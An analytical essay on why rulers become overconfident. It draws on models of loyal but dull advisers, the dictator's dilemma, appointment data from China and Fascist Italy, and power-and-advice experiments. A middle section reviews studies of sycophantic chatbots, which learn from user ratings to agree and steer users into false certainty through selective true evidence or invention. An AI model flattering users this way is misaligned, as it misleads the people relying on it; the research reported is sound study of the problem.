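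Egorov and Sonin fill the gap with an informal argument. An adviser hired for loyalty also gives advice on matters where betrayal isn't an issue, and there his ignorance does harm without protecting anyone. They attribute Putin's decision to invade Ukraine, and Nicholas II's decision to enter the First World War, to inner circles that failed to warn their leaders, not to treason. This is plausible, but the model explains only why a ruler might be badly informed, not why he would be confident. A rational ruler who had picked his advisers for their dullness would discount their promise of a quick victory.

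### A country that always cheers

Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that repression also makes it hard for a ruler who distrusts his advisers to judge the public mood for himself. The more people fear him, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him. He therefore knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

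*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the dilemma with the fall of Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's Communist ruler. In August 1968 he denounced the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia to tens of thousands of cheering people in Bucharest. In late 1989 he spoke in the same square to condemn unrest in Timişoara, and the crowd that party officials had gathered began to jeer. The film of the speech shows his shock, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

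Gehlbach and his colleagues accept that repression hides discontent, but they don't think this necessarily makes a ruler less secure. A repressive ruler also has police and soldiers ready, so he can stop a revolt more easily. The opposition has to guess at the ruler's popularity too, because when people are too frightened to speak, would-be rebels can't easily tell how many others would join them.

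In their model a ruler is popular with probability *p*, and neither he nor the opposition knows whether he is. Both see the same public signal, such as a crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability *f*, which rises with repression. The ruler then decides whether to call out his forces, which costs him something but always keeps him in power. If he doesn't, the opposition can challenge him at a cost *k*, as a share of what office is worth, and it wins if he is unpopular. After hearing cheers, the opposition stays at home as long as

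*f* ≤ [*k*/(1 − *k*)] × [*p*/(1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 40% and *k* at 30%, the limit is about 29%. Suppose the regime is mild and an unpopular ruler gets cheers only 20% of the time. A ruler who hears cheers is then 77% likely to be popular, so the opposition gives up and he can leave his troops in barracks. Up to the limit, hidden discontent protects the ruler because the cheering misleads the opposition too, and in this example one in five unpopular rulers survives as a result.

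In a harsher regime, where unpopular rulers get cheers half the time, the chance that a cheered ruler is popular falls to 57%, which is too low to deter the opposition. But if calling out the troops would use up 60% of what office is worth to him, the ruler will trust the cheers instead, since he has a 57% chance of being popular and the troops would leave him only 40% of the value. On this account, Ceauşescu took that kind of gamble and was overthrown.

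In a very harsh regime, cheers are almost no evidence that a ruler is popular. If unpopular rulers are cheered 90% of the time, a cheered ruler has a 43% chance of being popular. His security forces are so well prepared that he might lose only 20% of the value of office by using them, so he calls them out whether or not anyone is planning a revolt.

Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that the dilemma is real but arises only above a certain level of repression. Past that level the ruler must choose between mobilising against a threat that may not exist and ignoring one that may. There is a middle range of repression in which he gambles that the cheers are sincere, but it exists only if he was fairly unlikely to be popular to begin with. So Wintrobe was wrong to suggest that more power always gives a dictator more to fear. In this model a mildly repressive ruler whom the crowd cheers is perfectly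 safe, and an extremely repressive one can easily make himself safe.

A popular ruler in the middle zone can't prove that he is popular, but a partly rigged election helps. With the numbers above and *f* at 50%, he can arrange one that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one wins 57% of the time, and a victory will still convince the opposition to stay home. His chance of surviving without troops rises from 57% to 82%. Ceauşescu couldn't do this, because only official "national front" candidates stood in Romanian elections, so a victory proved nothing.

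Elections like these can also change how much repression a ruler wants. If building a police state is neither very easy nor very hard, he will choose more repression with elections than without them, because he depends less on honest cheering. If it is easy, he may choose less. In the abstract of their published article, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) mention only the first result, which they call paradoxical.

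The model treats repression as a single variable that makes both people more frightened and the police more effective. It wouldn't fit a government that had excellent riot police but let people complain freely, and such a government might escape the dilemma altogether.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Egorov and Sonin assume that somebody near the ruler knows more than he does, whereas Gehlbach and his colleagues assume in their main model that nobody does. In that model, the ruler and his enemies watch the same crowd and draw the same conclusion. If a police chief offered to count the discontented accurately and in secret, Gehlbach's ruler should accept, because he would then know when to call out the troops. Egorov and Sonin's ruler would have to consider what the police chief might do with the result.

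They also disagree about how repression causes harm. For Gehlbach and his colleagues, fear is enough, because frightened people cheer their ruler regardless of what happens to rulers who fall. For Egorov and Sonin, a ruler who kills his rivals hires worse advisers because he has more to lose if he falls. He would have no reason to do so if he could still count on a peaceful exile. An amnesty for fallen dictators would therefore improve the advice rulers get in Egorov and Sonin's model, but it would not make crowds more honest in Gehlbach's. Many real dictators probably have both bad advisers and dishonest crowds.

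In both models, though, the most repressive rulers often take precautions they don't need. Neither model includes a ruler who enters a foreign war because he misjudged the enemy.

### What appointments show

Egorov and Sonin cite five studies, four about China and one about Kenya, as confirming the loyalty-competence trade-off. The one with the most detailed data is a Chinese study, Mattingly's *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2022), which collected over 10,000 career appointments of 1,231 officers in the People's Liberation Army. Its main analysis used 674 senior officers from 1978 to 2019. Mattingly counted officers as loyal if they had served in a military region or district while a future paramount leader held a post overseeing it. He measured professionalism by combat experience since 1949 and by a degree from a university or military academy.

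Connections helped a great deal. About 41% of officers with a tie to a leader reached the party's Central Committee, compared with about 21% of those without one. The gap shrank to 15 percentage points once Mattingly allowed for age, background and other differences. Combat experience made a bigger difference: 31 points before those adjustments and 24 after. China's leaders generally wanted generals who were both loyal and professional, and to a fair extent they seem to have got them.

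The mix of generals on China's Central Committee changed when leaders felt threatened. Around the protests and leadership splits of 1987–89, and again around the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012, the share of generals with ties to a top leader rose from 21% to 39%. When tension with the United States over Taiwan grew in the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6% to 23%, and leaders put less weight on ties.

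This is what we would expect if danger at home makes rulers value loyalty more, but it is weaker evidence for Egorov and Sonin's mechanism. Mattingly shows that threatened leaders promoted more of their own people, but not that those people were worse at their jobs. He compares only a few periods of threat, all in one country. And the adviser in the model betrays the ruler by withholding a warning, not by sending tanks as a general can.

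Evidence from Fascist Italy bears more directly on information. In *Feather-Handed Fascists*, Grau-Vilalta, Vicari and Xamo (2025) matched the careers of 414 prefects, who represented the government in Italy's 90 provinces, with political police files on about 51,000 people. Comparing prefects within the same province between 1922 and 1939, they found that committed Fascists opened about 15% fewer files than the others.

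Education and experience didn't account for much of that gap, as they should have if loyal officials were just less able. Grau-Vilalta and his colleagues think that career officials watched dissidents closely to prove their loyalty, while early Fascists had no need to prove theirs. They also find some support for another explanation, that opponents went underground when an early Fascist arrived because these men had such harsh reputations. In either case, Mussolini got fewer files on a province's dissidents when he sent a trusted man there.

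Mediocre people may also be loyal for a simpler reason than the one in Egorov and Sonin's model. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) argues that if a ruler falls, an able official can hope that the next ruler will want him, while a mediocre one has nowhere else to go and so has more reason to keep his patron in power. The mediocre official would stay loyal even if he knew exactly how weak the ruler was.

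Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel found something like this in Argentina under military rule, where the least capable officers joined the secret police, partly because they had few prospects elsewhere. Their later book uses the careers of 15,000 Argentine officers. According to the University of Copenhagen (2026), they conclude that fear of a stalled career drives some officers to do a dictator's worst work and others to overthrow him. A ruler who hires mediocre men and then neglects them may therefore get poor advice and still risk a coup.

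Some rulers seem to find ways around the trade-off. The Hertie School's *Christian Gläßel explores trade-offs in officer command assignments in the Research Handbook* describes how the same Argentine dictatorship appointed capable officers and gave the most desirable commands to those most likely to be disgruntled. This is close to raising the wage in Egorov and Sonin's model. In a master's thesis on China under Xi Jinping, Liu argues that "weak experts" can be both competent and loyal. These officials did better on high-tech patents and used government money more efficiently. But Liu measures their loyalty partly by how much they praise Xi's campaigns, and officials who depend on a ruler have good reason to praise him whatever they feel.

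The ruler's ability may matter too. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model in which the adviser himself might seize power. A ruler who doubts that he could win such a contest may do best with no deputy, like Idi Amin of Uganda, who often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers choose someone of middling talent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a very capable ruler can safely appoint a very capable deputy, and he also needs to find one. Kemal Atatürk of Turkey had İsmet İnönü, a gifted soldier and diplomat who served him for most of his fifteen years in power and then succeeded him. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptions.

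## Can flattery mislead someone who reasons well and knows about it?

A ruler who has picked dull or frightened advisers should know it and discount what they tell him, as Xenophon's Hiero did. If rulers could always do this, flattery would leave them ignorant but not overconfident.

The best recent research on whether flattery can mislead informed, careful reasoners uses chatbots as the flatterers. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbots learn to agree. Researchers can also adjust how much a chatbot flatters and test the same chatbot on thousands of people, which they can't do with courtiers. Chatbots don't fear their users or hope for high office, so these studies reveal little about why courtiers flatter. The effect on the listener does apply to a court, because there too the listener says what he thinks and then hears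 something chosen to suit it.

### A listener who never reasons badly

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of starting to talk to a chatbot, he believed he was trapped in a false universe.

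The listener in the model reasons better than any real person. She uses Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of a belief by how much likelier the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. She is considering a yes-or-no question and starts out 50% sure of each answer. In each round she voices an opinion at random, with odds that match her beliefs, so if she is 70% sure of an answer she asserts it 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks privately at two facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A flattering one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, making it up if necessary. If she changed her mind, it would support her new opinion just as readily.

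Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the listener became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. They raised the share of flattering replies from none to all in steps of a tenth, and ran 10,000 conversations at each step. A listener who assumed that the chatbot was impartial almost never became that sure of the falsehood if the chatbot really was impartial. She did so significantly more often when one reply in ten was flattery, and half the time when every reply was. In that last case, the replies gave her no information about the outside world, and she became certain of whichever opinion she had happened to voice first.

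Made-up facts would mislead the listener some of the time even without flattery. To measure how often, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random. It misled her less often than the flattering chatbot did at every setting. Random inventions don't depend on what she already believes, so they don't build on her earlier mistakes.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looked for this kind of feedback in about 390,000 real messages between chatbots and people with delusional beliefs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the messages better than one in which only the person influenced the chatbot. But the study included only people with such beliefs, so we can't infer from it how a careful reasoner would have fared.

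### A courtier who never lies

A courtier who invents reports may get caught, but he can do a lot of damage with true ones.

Suppose a king wonders whether his neighbour is weak, when the neighbour is actually strong. Every morning the king's chamberlain receives two honest reports from the border, and each has a 40% chance of making the neighbour look weak. The king says what he thinks, and the chamberlain then reads him one of the reports, choosing one that agrees with the king if there is one.

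When the king says that the neighbour is weak, the chamberlain can find a report that agrees unless both reports point the other way, which happens on 36% of mornings (0.6 × 0.6). On the other 64%, the king hears a true report that supports his mistake. If he assumes the report was picked at random, he should multiply his odds that the neighbour is weak by 1.5 (0.6/0.4) after a supporting report and divide them by 1.5 after a contrary one. Starting from 50%, he will be 99% sure once he has heard twelve more supporting reports than contrary ones. If he kept saying that the neighbour was weak, that would take about six weeks.

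Early on, though, an undecided king will sometimes say, correctly, that the neighbour is strong, and then the chamberlain can find a report to support him 84% of the time. So the reports tend to correct the king as long as he is less than 71% sure of his mistake, but above that level they tend to make him surer of it.

Suppose a king's neighbour is not weak, but the king starts out 50% sure that he is. If the chamberlain flatters him, the king has about a 15% chance of ever becoming 99% sure. If the chamberlain read out reports at random, that chance would be 0.8%. For a king who starts out 77% sure, the chances are 57% with the flatterer and 2.6% with random reports. So truthful flattery is more dangerous to a ruler who already leans the wrong way.

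Chandra and colleagues also simulated a flattering chatbot that could report only true facts. It misled the trusting listener less often than one that could lie. But it still misled her significantly more often than an impartial chatbot did, even when only one reply in ten was flattery.

### What it helps to know

Now suppose the king knows exactly how the chamberlain picks his reports. After saying that the neighbour is weak, he would expect to hear a supporting report 84% of the time if he was right and 64% if he was wrong. A supporting report should therefore multiply his odds by only 84/64, or about 1.31. If he hears a contrary report, both of the morning's reports must have been contrary, so he should divide his odds by 2.25.

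In 25 mornings of saying that the neighbour is weak, he will typically hear 16 supporting reports and 9 contrary ones. What he should conclude depends on what he knows about the chamberlain:

| | Supporting report | Contrary report | Belief that the neighbour is weak, after 25 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| King thinks reports are picked at random | odds × 1.5 | odds ÷ 1.5 | 94% |
| King knows how the chamberlain picks | odds × 1.31 | odds ÷ 2.25 | 5% |

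An honest chamberlain who picked reports at random would typically have brought the king 10 supporting reports and 15 contrary ones, leaving him at 12%. So a king who understands his flatterer perfectly learns more from the flatterer than he would from the honest man.

Hardly anyone understands a courtier that well, so Chandra and colleagues simulated a listener who knows how flattery works but not how often this chatbot flatters. She starts by treating every rate from never to always as equally likely, and revises her estimate as the conversation goes on. Knowing about flattery protected her a good deal, but not completely. When the chatbot could lie, it misled her more often than an impartial one only if between a tenth and a half of its replies were flattery. Above that, she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. When it could report only true facts, it misled her more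 often than an impartial one whenever at least a fifth of its replies were flattery. Truthful flattery worked better than lies on this listener, probably because it is harder to detect.

The traces are faint in the king's case. The chamberlain's reports will agree with the king on 60% of mornings if the neighbour is weak and the chamberlain honest, and on 64% if the neighbour is strong and the chamberlain always flatters. After a year of mornings, the king still couldn't reliably tell which situation he was in. If the chamberlain flattered him five times out of six instead of always, the two rates would be identical.

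The king could find out whether his chamberlain is a flatterer by sometimes claiming that the neighbour is strong. An honest chamberlain's reports would then agree with him 40% of the time, and a flatterer's 84%. Chandra's listener runs this test by accident while she is undecided, because she voices both opinions. As she becomes surer, she voices the other opinion less and less, so she stops testing the chatbot when she most needs to. A ruler could run the test deliberately, provided his courtiers believed he meant what he said each time.

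He could also avoid stating an opinion. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots flatter much more in response to statements than to questions, and more still when the user sounds certain. Turning the statements into questions reduced flattery more reliably than telling the chatbot not to flatter. This supports the advice that a boss with yes-men should keep his opinion to himself.

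The remaining danger for a well-informed listener is small. If she starts undecided and is right about how common flattery is, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. A single king might accept a 1% risk, but Chandra and colleagues worry about even small increases because so many people use chatbots.

But the theorem doesn't protect a king whose expectations are wrong. He may think most chamberlains are honest when his court has been promoting flatterers for years. Or he may think two reports came in when there were twenty. With twenty to choose from, the chamberlain can find a supporting one almost every morning, so the report he reads out is almost no evidence.

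Real people also don't always act on their suspicions. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling.

### Surer but no wiser

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse a flatterer who produces whatever evidence the listener's theory would predict. They prove that listeners who trust the flatterer will, on average, get no closer to the truth, though each will probably become more confident.

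Suppose 100 kings are each 70% sure that their neighbour is weak. About 70 of them say he is weak, and their chamberlains give them the kind of report that a weak neighbour would produce. The other 30 say he is strong and get the kind of report that a strong neighbour would produce. With the same 60% and 40% chances as before, about 54 kings hear that the neighbour looks weak and 46 hear that he looks strong. The 54 become 78% sure that he is weak, and the other 46 become only 61% sure. Their average confidence stays at 70% however long this goes on. In the end, about 70 kings will be certain that the neighbour is weak and about 30 will be certain that he is strong, whether he is really weak or strong.

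Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people. A chatbot showed them the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Each person guessed three times. After each guess, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the chatbot showed them another sequence.

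| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The sequences that fitted people's guesses also fitted the true rule, so the chatbot misled people without telling them anything false. The large drop in confidence in the random group was justified, because most of that group still had the wrong answer. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise people's thinking but was not told how to choose sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. This suggests the choice of evidence matters more than compliments, although the groups were too small to be sure.

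The task took about five minutes and had low stakes. People in the random group were more likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses), which may have somewhat distorted that comparison.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

People have more at stake in their own quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, that compared a chatbot that endorsed what people had done in a dispute with one that disapproved. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments,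 which used imaginary disputes. People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

One of these experiments is directly relevant to rulers' courts. The researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought better of the adviser when they believed it was human, but the flattery affected their judgment about equally in both cases. The flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

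Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a much more encouraging result. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill or giving to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. They then decided after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or without any chat.

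The ordinary chatbot did flatter people, in that about 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the way they were already leaning. But people who used it moved away from their initial leanings on average, and where there was a right answer, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further the way they were leaning.

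With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the considerations favoured the person's leaning. In the fuller of two analyses, the gain in accuracy shrank to 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Yet people were at least as certain of their answers as those who used the ordinary chatbot, and more certain on questions of preference.

Both results can be right, partly because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flatterer with a critic, so some of the gap may come from the critic making people doubt themselves. They left out a neutral adviser because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flatterer with no adviser. People can easily do better with a flatterer than with no adviser, but still do worse than they would with an honest one.

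A chatbot probably has more information about tax schedules than most people do, but its only information about a quarrel comes from one side. On the tax problem, 38% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised went against the person's leaning. People also probably care more about whether they behaved well in a quarrel than about their answer to a tax problem.

Averages can also hide disasters. The king who starts undecided and trusts his truthful flatterer ends up convinced of the truth about 85% of the time. Without advice, he would have stayed at 50%. A study of many such kings would correctly find that flatterers made them more accurate on average, but about one king in seven would still be ready to invade a strong neighbour.

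A ruler's treasurer knows things about the budget that the ruler doesn't, so even a flattering treasurer may be worth hearing. But when the ruler asks whether his own war is going well, he is closer to someone asking a friend who was right in a quarrel, and a flattering answer may tell him little.

People may also not keep an honest adviser. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. The candid version was more likely than the ordinary one to leave people less confident, though people changed their opinions about equally often with every version. They found the candid version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They didn't rate the two deliberately flattering versions any higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the ordinary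 chatbot to the more flattering one. People seem to like about as much flattery as ordinary chatbots give them, and to dislike getting less.

### Warning people about flattery

Warning people about flattery may not protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat, and two versions of it said that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective. But these people felt about as much in the right as people who saw no banner, and were about as willing to make amends.

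The results don't rule out a small benefit from the warning, since the warned groups felt very slightly less in the right. The warning, "may agree with you", was also vague, much closer to what Chandra's informed listener knows than to what the king with the perfect understanding knows. Even so, the experiment is bad news for rulers like Hiero, because learning to distrust their flatterer hardly changed what the participants believed about themselves.

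Older research on advertising found something similar. The marketing researcher Jaideep Sengupta and his student Elaine Chan had 55 students read a blatantly flattering leaflet from an imaginary department store, according to HKUST, their university in Hong Kong. They measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions, and questioned them again three days later. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* reports that the instant reactions had more influence on what followed than the considered opinions, even when people had consciously corrected for the flattery. An ideal Bayesian has no such instant reactions, so real people are probably easier to mislead than the models suggest.

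### Other voices and bad results

Chandra's listener has only one source of information, whereas a ruler usually has several advisers and can sometimes see the results for himself.

Suppose the trusting king also hears each morning from an honest adviser, who has his own sources and reads out a randomly chosen report. The tipping point then rises from 71% to 92%, so the king can be much surer of his mistaken belief and still recover. Above 92%, the flatterer finds more support for the mistake than the honest adviser finds against it, and the king keeps drifting away from the truth. With two honest advisers, he would drift back towards the truth however sure he was. More flatterers would make things worse, especially if the king mistook their agreement for independent confirmation.

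Results help because no courtier chooses them. Suppose the king loses a border skirmish, and this was nine times as likely if his neighbour was strong. The loss should undo a little under three weeks of the chamberlain's work on a king who is nearly certain, wrongly, that his neighbour is weak. Monthly skirmishes wouldn't stop such a king from becoming more certain, but weekly ones would. Many of a ruler's largest decisions, such as whether to start a war, produce no clear result until it is too late. Courtiers can also explain a defeat away, which the model leaves out.

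Chief executives are closer to rulers than chatbot users are, since they have many advisers and see regular results. For *Set up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed American chief executives, other managers and board members between 2001 and 2007. Executives whose colleagues flattered and agreed with them more tended to rate their own judgment more highly than their colleagues rated it. They were also less likely than other executives to change strategy when their companies did badly. This wasn't an experiment, so part of the link may exist because overconfident bosses attract or encourage flatterers. But it suggests that seeing bad results doesn't always correct the effects of flattery.

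A company's board can eventually dismiss a chief executive who gets poor results. *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012) reports Stern's finding that heavily flattered chief executives of struggling companies were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs. An absolute ruler has no board to dismiss him, so he may keep his flatterers and his failing strategy for much longer.

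## Does power itself make people worse at taking advice?

Most of the damage described so far depends on courtiers who withhold warnings, pick out agreeable reports or praise bad plans. Kant thought that holding power damages a ruler's judgment by itself. If he was right, a ruler would go wrong even with honest advisers, because he would make less use of good advice than other people do.

A king who ignores a warning may have become too sure of himself to listen, or he may have learned, correctly, that his ministers mostly issue warnings to ruin each other. It is hard to tell these explanations apart at a real court. Psychologists can separate them in a laboratory by giving everyone the same advice and changing only how powerful each person feels.

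### The same advice for everyone

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments like this. In the larger one, 254 adults looked at photographs of three jars of coins and guessed how much money was in each. Some then spent two minutes writing about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about what they had eaten in the last three days. Everyone then saw what they believed were another person's guesses, but were actually the correct answers to the nearest dollar. They could then change their own guesses.

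The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses $20, hears $40 and settles on $25 has moved a quarter of the way, so he has given the advice a weight of 0.25. When two people are about equally well informed, they usually do best to split the difference, which is a weight of 0.5.

| What people wrote about | Weight on advice | Confidence in their first guesses (1 to 7) |
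|---|---|---|
| Having power | 0.19 | 4.32 |
| Their meals | 0.26 | 3.96 |
| Lacking power | 0.28 | 3.90 |

People who had remembered having power were surer of their first guesses and listened less to advice, although their guesses were no more accurate than anyone else's. The other two groups hardly differed, so the effect seems to come from feeling powerful rather than powerless.

But the people who wrote about their meals also gave the advice only about half the weight it deserved. Most of the neglect in this experiment was ordinary stubbornness, and remembering having power increased the neglect by about a third.

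In the other experiment, 126 students guessed the tuition fees at seven universities and then saw the real guesses of earlier students, some good and some bad. Those who had written about having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had written about lacking it. Their final guesses were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the other group. See and colleagues call the powerful group significantly less accurate, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.086).

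They have better evidence that the powerful group wasted the advice. If everyone had always averaged their own estimate with the advice, the average error would have been $8,473 in the powerful group and $8,250 in the other. The powerful group's actual average error was $1,542 higher than that, while the other group's was only $498 higher.

Everyone grew more confident after seeing the advice, including the people who had largely disregarded it. See and colleagues suspect that the powerful group felt surer because they had stuck with their own judgment. A ruler who consults a council and then does what he had already planned may likewise end up more confident than before.

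See and colleagues also looked for the pattern outside the laboratory, asking 208 people who were about to start business school how much power they had at work. They then asked roughly four of each person's co-workers how open that person was to advice. The correlation between power and openness to advice was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero. It became significant, at −0.12, only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, including whether co-workers thought the person was a good leader. That adjustment is questionable, because co-workers may consider someone a good leader partly for listening to them.

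### A much bigger effect, and a reason for caution

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found far larger differences using a similar writing task. In one experiment, 132 students guessed the value of jars of coins. Those who had remembered having power gave the advice a weight of 0.14, while those who had remembered someone having power over them gave it 0.63. The gap was about 1.4 standard deviations, roughly three times the gap between the same two groups in See's experiment with coins.

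In another, 199 students guessed people's weights from photographs and then saw the guesses of an adviser who had supposedly scored either in the top 5% or about average. Students who had remembered lacking power ignored the top scorer completely on only 7% of their guesses. Those who had remembered having power did so on 56%, and they ignored the average adviser about as often. They also felt more competitive when their adviser was an expert. Tost and colleagues think that expertise threatens a powerful person's standing and that he responds by insisting on his own ability.

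The last experiment suggests a remedy. All 202 participants wrote about having power, but some expected to compete with their adviser in a later task and others expected to cooperate. Those who expected to compete ignored expert advice on 39% of their guesses, compared with 15% for those who expected to cooperate. If that result is right, powerful people can listen to experts well enough when they believe the expert is on their side.

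However, there is some doubt about these data. After Harvard investigators concluded that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, some of her co-authors set up the Many Co-Authors project to record who had handled the data in each joint paper. Its entry for this paper lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. The project publishes co-authors' reports without vetting them, and nothing in the entry suggests that these data are wrong.

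But the results would be surprising from any research team. Writing four or five sentences about an old memory supposedly cut how much of a stranger's advice people took from most of it to almost none. Unless an independent team finds the same thing, See's smaller effects are a safer guide.

### A replication that failed

Power might also make people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. A ruler with this problem would be slow to notice that his ministers choose their words out of fear. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked people to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who felt powerful were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves instead of to an onlooker. In two further experiments, those who felt powerful were more likely to forget that other people didn't share their knowledge.

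This result has not held up well. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated one of the experiments with 2,969 people. The original effect was 0.77 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 1.41). The new estimate was 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10), and even the top of that range is about an eighth of the original effect.

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and with online samples in the United States and Britain. The American online sample's results were in the direction Galinsky's theory predicts, but the others weren't, and the combined result was compatible with no effect.

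None of this directly contradicts the research on advice. See and colleagues measured perspective-taking in their coin experiment and found no clear connection with how much advice people took. But both lines of research rely on asking people to write about a time when they had power. See's and Tost's teams checked that this worked by asking participants how powerful they had felt in the situation they described. The answers show that people remembered a suitable occasion, but not that anyone felt powerful while guessing the coins' value.

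See's two experiments also give only moderately strong evidence. If remembering power made no difference, a gap in advice-taking at least as large as the one in the coin experiment would turn up about once in 200 tries, and one at least as large as in the tuition experiment about once in 27. Nobody seems to have tested either result on the scale of Ebersole's study. It seems more likely than not that feeling powerful makes people listen a little less, but a large replication could easily change that conclusion.

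### Feeling in control

See and colleagues think that power reduces listening mainly by raising confidence. *Illusory Control* (Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments on where that confidence might come from. It reports that people who feel powerful think they control things they can't. In one experiment, people predicted how a die would land and chose whether to roll it themselves or let someone else do it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008), everyone in the high-power group wanted to roll it, compared with 58% of the low-power group.

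The chance of a correct prediction is one in six whoever rolls, so this looks like an illusion. But rolling the die carries no penalty, and someone in an assertive mood might just enjoy it. *Power and overconfident decision-making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports more worrying evidence from five experiments, in which people who felt powerful made overconfident decisions and lost money as a result.

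One of the five studies measured the power people had at work instead of asking them to recall having power. The link with overconfidence disappeared when they weren't thinking about that power. A manager might therefore be overconfident at the office but not at home. An absolute ruler has fewer chances to forget his power, because his servants defer to him at home too.

### People who hold real power

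Park and colleagues surveyed chief executives, who have held real power for years, and found that the more heavily flattered ones were surer of their own judgment and slower to change a failing strategy. The survey compared chief executives only with each other, so having the top job can't explain the difference, and the study points to flattery instead.

Power also matters indirectly, through flattery. Park and colleagues say that chief executives with high social status in the business elite attract more flattery. Gaining status may therefore change what an executive hears, which may then change his opinion of himself. That would support Mill, who blamed deference, more than Kant.

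It doesn't seem to take much praise. Social Science Space reports that colleagues and close subordinates admitted to giving the chief executive an average of 3.64 compliments in a year that slightly exaggerated his grasp of strategy. If ten people each did this, he would hear about three a month, plus any they didn't admit to. Roberto (2012) notes that the researchers found only an indirect link between flattery and company performance, through flattery's effect on the chief executive.

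David Owen, a doctor who became Britain's foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson think that power can change a leader's personality. In 2009 they published a study of American presidents and British prime ministers over the previous hundred years, and proposed a new disorder called hubris syndrome. Bookforum's *Is Political Hubris an Illness?* quotes some of its signs, including impetuosity and "a refusal to listen to or take advice".

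Owen writes in HuffPost's *Creon's Fatal Flaw* that seven of the 14 signs of hubris syndrome are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, and two more belong to other recognised disorders. Owen and Davidson argue that hubris syndrome is nonetheless different, because leaders develop it only after gaining power. Owen (2010) adds in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* that the syndrome tends to fade once they lose power. He also acknowledges that he was trying to define a new syndrome forty years after giving up clinical medicine.

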